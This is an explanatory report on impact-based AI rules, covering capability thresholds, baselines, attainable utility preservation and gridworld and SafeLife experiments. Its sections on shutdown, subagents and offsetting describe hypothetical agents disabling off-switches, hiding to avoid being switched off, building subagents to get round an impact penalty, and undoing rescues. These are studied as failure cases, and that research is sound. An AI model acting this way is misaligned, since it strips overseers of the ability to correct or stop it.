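# Measuring attainable utility and setting capability thresholds for impact-based AI rules

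## What an impact-based trigger is

An impact-based AI rule takes effect when an AI system changes what someone can do by more than a set amount. This condition is the rule's trigger. Once a system meets the trigger, its developer has new duties, such as running safety tests, reporting to a government, or restricting who may use the system.

Few AI rules currently work this way. Laws mostly tie their triggers to the computation used to train a model and the revenue of the company behind it. AI companies' own safety policies mostly use capability, meaning what a model can do. Attainable utility fits the idea of an impact-based rule rather well, but it comes from research on artificial agents, and no known law uses it as a trigger. Anyone who wants to write such a rule has to combine and adapt work that others did for other purposes.

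### Why regulators use thresholds

Duties cost money and attention, and most firms and models don't warrant the heavier ones. An outside audit of whether a model could help someone build a weapon may be well worth the cost for the developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, but a start-up whose small model sorts invoices gains nothing from it. Regulators need a way to tell these firms apart without studying each one in depth.

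The usual trigger is a threshold. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, define it as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. For example, American banks with $250 billion or more in assets count as systemically important, and the Federal Reserve watches them more closely. Most risks vary continuously, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge, so a bank with $249 billion is about as dangerous to the financial system as one with $251 billion. But with a threshold, firms can tell whether they face the extra scrutiny, and officials can spend their time on a short list.

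### Four things a trigger can measure

Suppose a company trains a model that is good at breaking into computer networks. A hospital's security team could use it to find and fix security holes, but a criminal could use it to exploit the same holes and steal patient records. A regulator worried about this misuse could tie a trigger to the model's inputs, its capabilities, the risk it creates, or its actual impact.

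The main input in AI rules is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform in training the model. The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold, as did a Biden administration executive order that the American government has since rescinded. Compute is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it does not measure a model's ability to hack. A small model trained mainly on hacking could fall below the threshold while a huge, harmless one exceeds it. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, therefore treats compute as at best an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

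A capability trigger would be based on tests of the model. For example, evaluators might build a set of practice networks and count how many the model can enter. This is the most common approach in company policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve published policies and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share. Test results are much more informative about break-ins than compute is, but they aren't available until there is a model to test. They also depend on the user's skill, since an expert may get into a well-defended network with a model that wouldn't get a novice in. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes company thresholds for often leaving open whether they refer to the model's raw ability or to what a novice or an expert could do with it.

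*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. It sketches a threshold for cybercrime under which the likelihood that criminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. That likelihood depends not only on the model's ability but also on how many criminals there are, how competent and willing they are, and how well their targets have prepared. If every hospital had already fixed the security flaws the model can find, the model's score on the practice networks would stay the same, but the risk would be much smaller.

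One way to combine likelihood and severity into a single number is to multiply them. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk this way, as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year of an attack that costs a hospital group $500 million. The expected harm is $10 million. If an AI model raises the chance to 3%, the expected harm rises to $15 million. The single number is convenient, but it hides the difference between a likelier, smaller loss and a rare, enormous one, which many people care about. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing $100 billion also comes to $10 million. Perhaps for this reason, regulators of other industries more often set several pairs of likelihood and severity, at least where deaths are at stake, as Koessler and colleagues note.

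In principle, regulators should want to measure risk, but reliable estimates are hard to get. American aviation rules can require that the chance of a catastrophic failure be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour because engineers have long records of how aircraft parts fail. Frontier AI has no comparable record. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when choosing whether to release a model.

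Realised impact is what happens after a model is released, including how many people use it, how many break-ins investigators trace to it, and how much those break-ins cost. Nobody has to predict these consequences, but by the time the figures come in, it is too late to require a test before release. If the developer has published the model's weights (the files needed to run it), the developer may not know who is using the model.

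In this report, the "impact" in an impact-based rule is a change in what people are able to do. If a model gives thousands of people the ability to break into hospital networks, it has already had this kind of impact even if none of them has tried, so a count of break-ins would not measure it.

Compute and capability are both proxies, measurable quantities that rule-makers use in place of the one they care about. Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and compute a very imperfect one. But a better proxy doesn't always make a better trigger. Bommasani and colleagues add some practical tests: when the quantity becomes measurable, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether an outsider can check the answer. The lack of an outside check has caused problems before, when an earlier AI policy in New York let firms decide for themselves whether it covered them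 and firms widely concluded that it did not.

### Quantity, baseline and threshold

A rule about change needs a quantity to measure, a threshold, and a baseline, which is the real or hypothetical state of affairs that the change is measured from.

Noise limits show how the choice of baseline can change which factories a trigger catches, even when the threshold is precise. Suppose a town orders factories to install soundproofing if their noise rises more than 3 decibels above last year's level. A factory that starts at 50 decibels and gets 2 decibels louder every year never meets the trigger. After ten years it is at 70 decibels, a hundred times its original sound power, and it still doesn't have to install soundproofing. If the town instead measures from silence and sets the limit at 55 decibels, the same factory crosses it in three years. A second factory, whose noise jumps from 30 to 35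 decibels when it installs a new fan, meets the first trigger but stays well below the second.

AI rules have the same structure, though some leave parts of it unspecified. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) calls for further analysis when a model can significantly enable non-experts to create biological threats "as compared to other baseline resources". The quantity is what non-experts can do, the threshold is "significantly", and the baseline is "other baseline resources". Whether a model meets the threshold depends heavily on which resources are in the baseline, because a model that adds a lot to a library and a search engine may add very little to last year's chatbots.

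Marginal risk and uplift are both measured against a baseline. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, not the total risk. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. This definition leaves open whether the comparison group may use some *other* AI system. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), studies of uplift in weapons and hacking have typically compared a model's output with what people can find through internet searches.

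*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names the main alternatives. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline is a world that includes the AI models already available, even the most dangerous ones.

The earlier example of the model that breaks into networks, again with invented numbers, shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a novice gets into a practice network 5% of the time with the tools of 2023, 25% with the best model already on the market, and 28% with the new model. The new model adds 23 percentage points against the pre-AI baseline and 3 against the post-AI baseline. A rule with a threshold of 10 points would apply in the first case but not the second, even if nobody made a mistake in the testing.

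If criminals can already buy a tool that works 25% of the time, withholding one that works 28% of the time may protect very few hospitals, and it puts a careful developer at a disadvantage against a careless one. But under a post-AI baseline, a long run of 3-point increases can add up to a large one without any single release setting off the trigger. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep" and treats the choice between a fixed historical baseline and a moving one as an open question. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two questions. A post-AI baseline is suited to measuring what difference a release will make given everything else on the market, while a pre-AI baseline is suited to measuring how far AI as a whole has changed what people can do. A regulator could reasonably want to know both, but a single trigger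 has to use one baseline.

In practice, the baseline is often hard to identify. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk and ask whether AI poses risks beyond those society is used to from earlier technology such as search engines, which is in effect a pre-AI baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list other possible baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no baseline that companies share. A developer's claim that its model poses little marginal risk therefore means little unless the developer says what it compared the model with.

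Some harms have no obvious pre-AI baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical records and expert judgement to estimate the risk that would exist if nobody used language models, then works out how much the models add. This method suits cybercrime, which long predates language models, but it suits loss of control less well, because an AI system that escapes human oversight has no counterpart in a world without AI.

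### Attainable utility

Attainable utility is one way to express what someone is able to do as a number. It measures how well an agent or person could achieve a given goal from a given situation if they acted as well as possible.

A woman wants to catch a flight. With the motorway open, her best plan gives her a 90% chance of making it. Then an accident closes the motorway, and her best remaining plan, a bus and a train, gives her a 40% chance. Her attainable utility for the goal of catching the flight has dropped by 50 percentage points. Her neighbour, who plans to spend the day in the garden, has lost nothing. Turner (2019) makes much the same point in *Deducing Impact* with a traffic jam that is a big deal to commuters who are running late but that nobody else really cares about.

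The number describes her best available plan, whatever she goes on to do. If she overslept and missed the flight with every road clear, her attainable utility at dawn would still have been 90%. Attainable utility also measures only whether people can do better or worse by a goal, so it misses changes that merely make their lives different. In the discussion under Turner's essay *Attainable Utility Theory*, a commenter gave the example of a taxi driver whose passenger announces a destination. The commenter suggested that this has an impact on the driver because it determines what he does for the next half-hour. Turner replied that if the driver is indifferent between destinations, he has learned something but can get what he wants exactly as well as before. That is a choice about what to measure, and the commenter was not obviously wrong to want a different one.

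The idea grew out of a problem with artificial agents. Turner and Multicore, in *Impact Regularization*, describe an AI that gets more reward the faster it crosses a room, so its best policy is to sprint and wreck whatever is in the way. Its designers would certainly forget something if they tried to list everything it must not break. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed instead penalizing the agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals, which they calculate from the best score it could reach on each. An agent that smashes a vase can no longer do well at any goal that involves the vase, so it incurs a penalty even if nobody thought to mention vases.

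This method gives a rule-maker a quantity to measure and a baseline, which is the agent doing nothing, but it doesn't give a threshold. The agent's penalty grows with the size of the change, and there is no point at which new duties begin, so a regulator would have to set one. The regulator would also have to change the subject of the measurement from the agent's own abilities to those of the people who use it or are harmed by it.

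For the model that breaks into networks, the natural version would compare the best a novice could do at getting into a hospital's system with the model and the best they could do without it. An uplift trial comes close to this, but it measures what participants actually managed in the time they had. People rarely get the most out of a tool they have never used before, so a trial could easily understate what the model makes possible. The size and kind of impact also depend on which goals someone has chosen to count, since the same model raises the attainable utility of both the criminal who wants to get in and the security team that wants to find the holes first.

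## How attainable utility is defined and compared with a baseline

Turner and colleagues developed their definition for an artificial agent in a small simulated world, where a programmer can list every situation and every possible move. Nobody can do that for a hospital's computer network, but the simple setting makes it easy to see which choices affect the number. Anyone who writes a rule about what people can do will face most of the same choices.

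### States, actions and Q-values

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as "the robot is at the door and the vase is on the table". In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to a new state that sometimes depends partly on chance. One available action is the no-op, which means doing nothing for one step.

A reward function expresses a goal in numbers. If the goal is to keep a vase whole, the agent might receive 1 for each step at which the vase is whole and 0 for each step after it breaks. A reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor, so later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.996, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, a reward 250 steps away counts for a little over a third of its original value. An agent that receives 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for this γ.

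Attainable utility is formally defined as the Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect for a goal if it takes action a in state s and then acts optimally for that goal. If catching the flight is worth 1 and we ignore discounting, taking the bus after the accident had a Q-value of 0.4 for the woman with a flight to catch.

### The penalty

Turner and colleagues call their method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The agent has a main goal, with reward R, and its designer also supplies a set of auxiliary goals. For each action, the agent works out how far its Q-value for every auxiliary goal would differ from what it would be after a no-op, and adds up the differences:

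Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

The vertical bars mean that a gain of 3 and a loss of 3 both count as 3. The agent then tries to get as much as it can of a reduced reward:

AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Suppose a robot can cross a room by a shortcut that smashes a vase or a detour that goes around it. Here are invented Q-values for three auxiliary goals, with each route treated as a single action.

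| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vase whole | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reach the window | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Stay near the charger | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The shortcut has a penalty of 11 and the detour a penalty of 1. The scale term is the total of the "do nothing" column, which is 20, so the scaled penalties are 0.55 and 0.05. If crossing the room is worth 1 by the shortcut and 0.9 by the slower detour, the robot takes the detour whenever λ is above 0.2.

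The formula needs a scale term because the size of a utility number is arbitrary. Tripling every reward in the auxiliary set would not change how the agent pursues each of those goals, but it would raise the shortcut's penalty from 11 to 33. The scale would also rise, from 20 to 60, so the ratio would stay at 0.55.

This version of the scale term solves only part of the problem, because it changes when the designer adds a constant to the rewards. Adding 1 to every auxiliary reward at every step, whatever the agent does, doesn't change how anyone should pursue the goals either. But with γ at 0.996, it adds 250 to every Q-value, so the scale rises from 20 to 770 while the penalties stay the same. The designer would then have to set λ above 7.7 to save the vase. Turner and colleagues offer a second version that divides by the penalty of some mild action instead, and they prove that added constants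 then cancel out. If the mild action is the detour, the shortcut has eleven times its impact, however the designer writes the rewards. A regulator could similarly state a model's impact as a multiple of some familiar change, such as the arrival of search engines.

Neither version specifies how much one goal should count relative to another, so the designer's choice of units for each goal sets the weights. For example, if the designer triples the rewards for the vase goal alone, the shortcut's scaled penalty rises from 0.55 to 0.775.

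λ is the price of impact in terms of the main goal. Turner and colleagues say that, loosely, it expresses how far the designer suspects the main goal is wrong. A designer who trusts the goal completely would set λ to zero. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give another reading that is closer to a regulator's problem: each λ corresponds to some limit on impact, at which an agent that had to respect the limit would choose the same plan as one that pays the price. A tax on pollution and a cap on pollution are related in the same way.

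A natural way to find a good λ is to start high, so that the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing harm. If the example had no detour, the robot would stay where it is when λ is above about 1.8 and smash the vase when λ is below that. No setting would make the robot both useful and harmless, and a designer lowering λ in steps would learn this only when the robot broke the vase.

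### Three baselines

The formula compares acting with doing nothing at the current step. Researchers have also considered two other baselines, and each of the three fails in some cases.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Turner and colleagues object that it can penalize the normal course of events, such as the moving hands of a clock. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show how this can lead an agent to interfere. In their example, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent cannot restore the starting state, so it can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt first. A starting-state baseline makes sense only if the world was in good order at the start and should have stayed that way.

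The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything. The clock's hands would have moved and the customer would have eaten in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose a vase is moving along the belt towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so an unbroken vase is a departure from the baseline, and the agent receives a penalty for it at every step. Its best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call offsetting. The inaction baseline rests on the assumption that the processes already under way at the start would have led to an acceptable outcome, but here they would have broken the vase.

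Turner and colleagues chose the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares acting now with doing nothing now and takes everything the agent has already done as given. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase. After that, the unbroken vase is part of the baseline, and the agent gains nothing by breaking it. This baseline assumes that people and other processes keep adjusting to the agent, so impact should be measured against the world's current course.

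However, some offsetting is desirable. Lindner and colleagues borrow an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. An agent that looks ahead is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door behind it, so it has no reason to do so. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent should undo side effects of the means it used, like the open door, but leave alone the task's intended consequences, like the rescued vase. They conclude that no existing baseline distinguishes between these two kinds of effects.

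These three baselines have rough counterparts in AI rules. A pre-AI baseline fixed at 2023 is like the starting state, and using it makes it easy to blame a new model for changes unrelated to AI, such as criminals having had more years to practise. Today's world without AI is closer to the inaction baseline, but someone has to imagine that world. A post-AI baseline resembles stepwise inaction because it includes earlier releases.

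The resemblance does not extend to risk creep. AUP penalizes an agent at each step, so ten changes of 3 points add up to about the same penalty as one change of 30. A regulator using a post-AI baseline could get a similar effect by keeping a running total of the increases and applying the heavier duties once the total passes the threshold.

### Counting all changes or only losses

After choosing a baseline, designers must choose how to turn the difference from it into a number. Krakovna and colleagues call this the deviation measure. An older approach checked only whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. This gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible act, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred, so an agent that has already broken one has no reason to spare the others.

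Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead. They define the reachability of one state from another as the expected value of γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent needs if it takes the best route. It is 1 for the state the agent is already in and 0 for a state it can never reach. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all N possible states:

Relative reachability = (1/N) Σₛ max(Reach(baseline, s) − Reach(current, s), 0)

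The "max" means that only losses count. If the agent can reach a state more easily than before, that state contributes zero.

Relative reachability grows as the agent breaks more vases, but by less each time. In a room of a hundred vases that the agent can break but not repair, a state is a list of which vases are whole. If speed doesn't matter (γ = 1), breaking one vase rules out half of all the states and gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking ten gives a penalty of 0.999, so breaking the other ninety adds almost nothing. An AUP penalty with one equally weighted auxiliary goal per vase would instead rise by a hundredth of the total for each vase broken.

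Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and AUP fit a common template. The designer lists some sources of value, finds how much the agent can get from each in the current state and in the baseline, applies a function to each difference, and takes a weighted sum of the results. Relative reachability uses states as its sources of value, and AUP uses reward functions. The designer chooses the function separately, so they could build a version of AUP that counts only losses or a version of relative reachability that counts every change.

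Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for becoming more capable in order to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the agent predicts that people will switch it off if it does nothing, and that it could avoid this by hiding in the factory. Hiding would leave it better able to pursue almost any goal than it would be after shutdown. The agent would receive no penalty for this gain if only losses counted, but it receives a large one when every change counts, which gives people a better chance of correcting its goal.

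An agent penalized for every improvement will make fewer of them. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing all differences can hinder desirable change more than penalizing only losses does. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose AI controller finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, but an impact penalty discourages the controller from using it.

A rule about misuse would probably count changes in a third way. It should count only gains in ability for the criminal who wants to break into hospitals, and only losses for the hospitals, because neither a less able criminal nor a better defended hospital is a harm the rule needs to prevent. The shutdown argument doesn't change this for hospitals, since it applies to an agent whose own abilities are being measured.

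### How far ahead to look

Turner and colleagues use another shutdown example to show that the formula can miss almost all of an effect if it measures only one step ahead. The agent's only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is on. The agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch at the first or second step.

If the agent disables the switch at the first step, its Q-value is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 when γ is 0.996. For doing nothing at the first step, Turner and colleagues give γ/(1 − γ), which is 249. The second value is nearly as high because a Q-value is calculated as if the agent acts optimally afterwards, which here means disabling the switch at the second step. The penalty is the difference between the two values, which is only 1. On a strict reading, the penalty should be 0 because the agent is still on while it waits, which makes the problem slightly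 worse.

If the agent instead does nothing at both steps, it shuts down and its attainable utility is 0. Compared with this baseline, the same act has a penalty of about 250. Both calculations use the same act, goal and discount factor, and only the length of the inaction differs, so the time horizon is part of the baseline. Two regulators could both describe their baseline as "doing nothing" and calculate penalties that differ by a factor of 250.

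The usual remedy is a rollout, a simulation of what happens next. One branch begins with the action and the other with a no-op. In both branches, the agent then does nothing for some number of steps before the comparison. In the example, the agent is still running in one branch and off in the other, so the penalty is large. Turner and colleagues compare the branches at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this misses anything that happens after that step, and they instead take a discounted average over the whole future.

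Rollouts can mislead when they assume that the agent does nothing after its first action. As Lindner and colleagues put it, such an agent can jump but can't prepare to land, so the simulation makes a safe jump look like a fall. They recommend simulating what the agent would actually do next. The same applies to people. A novice's first afternoon with a hacking model may show little about what the novice could do with it after six months. But a simulation of those six months would overstate the danger if it left out the hospital's response.

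### When there is no way to do nothing

This comparison assumes that doing nothing is well defined and harmless. That is usually true for a cleaning robot, but if an agent driving a car on a highway does nothing, the car will probably crash. The more harmful the baseline, the more damage an agent can do without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. An agent that spills coffee in the car receives no penalty for the spill, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

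Krakovna and colleagues accept that one could choose a better default, such as "follow the road", but find it hard to state one without reference to the particular task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a safe default policy, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. I think the objection is weaker for a rule about new models, since a developer can simply not release one, but stronger for a model that hospitals already depend on, since doing nothing could mean either leaving it running or switching it off.

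Small actions can have large, unpredictable effects in a chaotic system such as the weather, so the world in which an agent moves its arm may eventually look completely different from the world in which it doesn't. Under a simple comparison of the two, every action would count as high-impact. Lindner and colleagues favour an idea from earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein, which is to compare the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over all the other disturbances. Moving an arm may change which day a storm arrives without making storms more likely. Comparing average success rates in two groups of people has the same advantage over comparing two individuals.

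### Agents that change what they could have done

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it wants to restrict its own later choices even though it has learned nothing new. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong (2020) argues that penalties like AUP's make agents inconsistent in this way.

Suppose a robot's only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, and its route takes it past the button. On the way, its Q-value for the button rises from 40 to 70 and falls back to 40, which gives a total penalty of 60. Before it sets off, the robot could instead weld its steering so that it can never turn towards the button. Its Q-value would drop from 40 to 0, for a penalty of 40, and the rest of the trip would add no penalty. The robot therefore welds its steering because the total penalty is smaller, even though it was never going to press the button.

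Armstrong finds that the inconsistency comes from defining impact through the best the agent *could* do, which gives the agent a reason to change what it could do. The stepwise baseline is not the cause, even though it resets at every step. A measure that involves no such optimization would avoid the problem, at least formally. Armstrong adds that a designer can also remove the inconsistency on paper by describing the welded steering as a feature of the world and not as a limit on the agent's choices, but the robot would still weld its steering.

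This may not always be bad, since an agent that gives up abilities it doesn't need may be safer. In a rule, it would matter most whether the restriction lasts, because a developer has a reason to restrict a model just before a capability test. The test gives a fair picture of what users can do if the restriction is permanent, but the result is of little use if the developer can lift the restriction the next day.

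In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) review another of Armstrong's objections, this one about subagents. AUP measures what the agent itself can do, so an agent that would be penalized for becoming more powerful could build a second machine, outside its control, to take the powerful actions instead. The first agent's Q-values might hardly change. This gets around a penalty on gains but not one on losses, because the agent is still penalized if its own abilities fall. Rule-makers therefore need to decide in advance which system or group of systems to measure. A test of one model on its own could miss what that model does when it can call on several others.

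### Choosing the goals

Turner and colleagues hoped to avoid most of the argument over which goals to count. They argue that an action that reduces an agent's ability to pursue one goal tends to reduce its ability to pursue others. Breaking the equipment in a factory, for example, makes it harder to build many kinds of product. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of arbitrary goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if that goal isn't among them. They found some support for this in small simulated worlds, where randomly generated goals were enough to make an agent careful.

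That argument works best for broad changes. Suppose a model gives novices a dangerous ability with a single pathogen and changes nothing else. If one auxiliary goal in a thousand concerns that pathogen, and all the goals carry equal weight, then raising the chance of success at that goal from zero to certainty raises the average by only a tenth of a percentage point. A regulator who cares about the pathogen has to deliberately include a goal that concerns it and give that goal a large weight. Krakovna and colleagues similarly suggest that designers could give more weight to the states people care about, and learn the weights from human feedback. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* defines side effects through an agent's ability to do future tasks, and leaves the choice of those tasks for later work.

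Lindner and colleagues think a satisfactory impact measure can't be neutral about values. In their main version of the chemical plant example, the penalty depends on the mass of waste the plant releases. The plant can run on several reactions, and the AI controller picks the one that produces the least waste per unit of product. But that waste might be mostly poison, while another reaction would release a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Adjusting λ doesn't help, since a high λ makes the controller shut the plant down and a low one lets it release the poison.

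Naiff and Goel make the same point on a larger scale with another example from Armstrong. An AI's actions tilt the Earth slightly off balance and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. Measured by the mass moved, this is a far greater impact than killing every human being. This ranking is wrong, and the only way to explain why is to say that people care much more about human lives than about orbits.

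A defender of AUP could reply that it measures the ability to achieve goals, not mass, and that a small shift in an orbit a billion years from now has very little effect on anyone's ability to do anything. I find this convincing, but it only moves the values into the list of goals and the choice of whose abilities to measure. For example, an agent might be able to do everything on its list just as well after the people around it had died.

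Naiff and Goel hope, more modestly, that people disagree less about impact than about value. They suggest that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a high-impact act, though not about whether it was good. If people do disagree about impact, Naiff and Goel propose taking the highest estimate, so that an act counts as impactful if it is impactful to anyone. This is cautious, but it lets whoever is most sensitive to each kind of change decide, and with enough people, almost every release would count as high-impact. Averaging the estimates would avoid that, but could easily hide a severe loss to a small group.

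## Experiments with agents penalised for their impact

In 2019 and 2020, researchers tested these choices on simulated agents. The agents were tiny by current standards, and their behaviour is a poor guide to what a modern AI system would do. But the researchers could change one part of the penalty, keep everything else the same, and see how the agent's behaviour changed, which nobody can do with a law.

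### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, which are small boards where an agent can move one square in any of four directions or do nothing. Each board has a task and one way to do damage:

- In Options, the shortest path to the goal square pushes a crate into a corner, where it is stuck for good.
- In Damage, a person paces across the path, and the agent can bump into them.
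- In Correction, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch.
- In Offset, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and it can then put the vase back to break.
- In Interference, a pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent can block it.

An agent scored 1 for completing the task and lost 2 for causing damage, but it never observed the deduction. Completing the task without damage therefore scored 1, doing nothing scored 0, and completing it with damage scored −1. In Correction, the agent could not reach the goal without interfering with the switch, so the best possible score was 0.

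For each trial, a program generated 30 auxiliary goals by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. None of these goals was designed to protect crates or people. In Options, five random goals were enough to make the agent careful. Turner and colleagues count this as evidence that abilities to achieve different goals are linked, since otherwise they would have needed an enormous number of random goals before one happened to protect the crate. But the board has only a few dozen states, so a stuck crate interferes with almost any goal.

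They then ran an ablation study, which means changing one part of a system at a time to see what that part does.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
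| AUP, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Full AUP and the two versions with other baselines had the same auxiliary goals and λ (0.67), and all could plan nine steps ahead. With the starting state as its baseline, the agent took extra actions to block the pallet. With the inaction baseline, it left the pallet alone but put the rescued vase back on the belt. With full AUP's stepwise baseline, it did neither.

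The agent with no penalty also passed Offset and Interference, because it had nothing to gain by breaking the vase or blocking the pallet. The penalty gave the other agents a reason to do these things. A badly chosen baseline can therefore cause harm that would not have happened if there were no rule.

In Correction, the version without rollouts and the starting-state version never compare disabling the off-switch with being shut down, so the penalty is too small to stop them. The losses-only version makes that comparison but doesn't penalise staying switched on, because that is a gain. Relative reachability fails Correction for the same reason, and fails Offset because it uses the inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with AUP's baseline and deviation measure, which suggests that these two choices matter more here than whether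 the penalty counts goals or states.

Krakovna and colleagues reached a similar result by testing every combination of three baselines and three deviation measures. One of their boards has a box that the agent must push aside, either into a corner or to the right. Both moves are irreversible, since the agent can push the box back from the right only by ending up on the other side. The older measure treats all irreversible acts alike, so with all three baselines it didn't stop the agent from taking the shorter route and pushing the box into the corner. Relative reachability and attainable utility, each combined with the stepwise baseline, avoided all the bad behaviour in the tests.

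The researchers chose boards to expose failures they had already thought of, so a perfect record on these boards proves fairly little. Krakovna and colleagues call avoiding these failures a bare minimum and say there may be others they have not considered.

### Why someone has to choose λ

Turner and colleagues also found that an agent with λ above 1 never finished by reaching the goal. This follows from the formula. The simulation ends when the agent reaches the goal square, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, and all its Q-values drop to zero. The penalty is then the total of everything it could have achieved by doing nothing, which is also the scale term. One divided by the other is 1, so the reward for finishing is

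1 − λ × 1 = 1 − λ.

At the default λ of 0.67, finishing is worth 0.33. At 1.2 it is worth −0.2, so the agent does better by staying away from the goal. Very small values of λ penalise impact too little, and in Options the agent began to cause side effects again.

The limit of 1 reflects the reward the designer chose for reaching the goal. If that reward were 10, the limit would be 10. The limit also depends on the simulation stopping when the task is finished, which oddly counts as losing everything. So the designer still has to decide how much impact is acceptable for a given task.

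If λ is set very high, the agent may never move, which gives it no impact by this measure but makes it useless. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this literature uses inaction as a reference point for impact but not to judge how well an agent performs. Raising λ also can't always make up for a bad comparison. The version without rollouts left its off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that setting it would never have reached the goal on the other boards.

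### SafeLife

A gridworld with a few dozen states is small enough for a program to learn the value of every action in every state. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has, so a small disturbance can spread and change the whole board.

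The agent earned rewards for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. The boards also contained green patterns, which had no effect on its reward. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. A perfect score was 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically added 4. The score uses an inaction baseline, whereas the agent's penalty uses a stepwise one.

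The experiment used only one auxiliary goal. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the reward for the auxiliary goal. A second network learned over a million steps how well the agent could do at this goal. The agent then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty whose λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. This version of the penalty had no scale term.

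The table compares the AUP agent with one trained with the same algorithm but no penalty. The last column describes a cruder agent that lost reward for every cell that differed from its state at the start of the game.

| Task | AUP's side effects, compared with no penalty | AUP's reward, compared with no penalty | Agent penalized for any change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
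| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns, new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |

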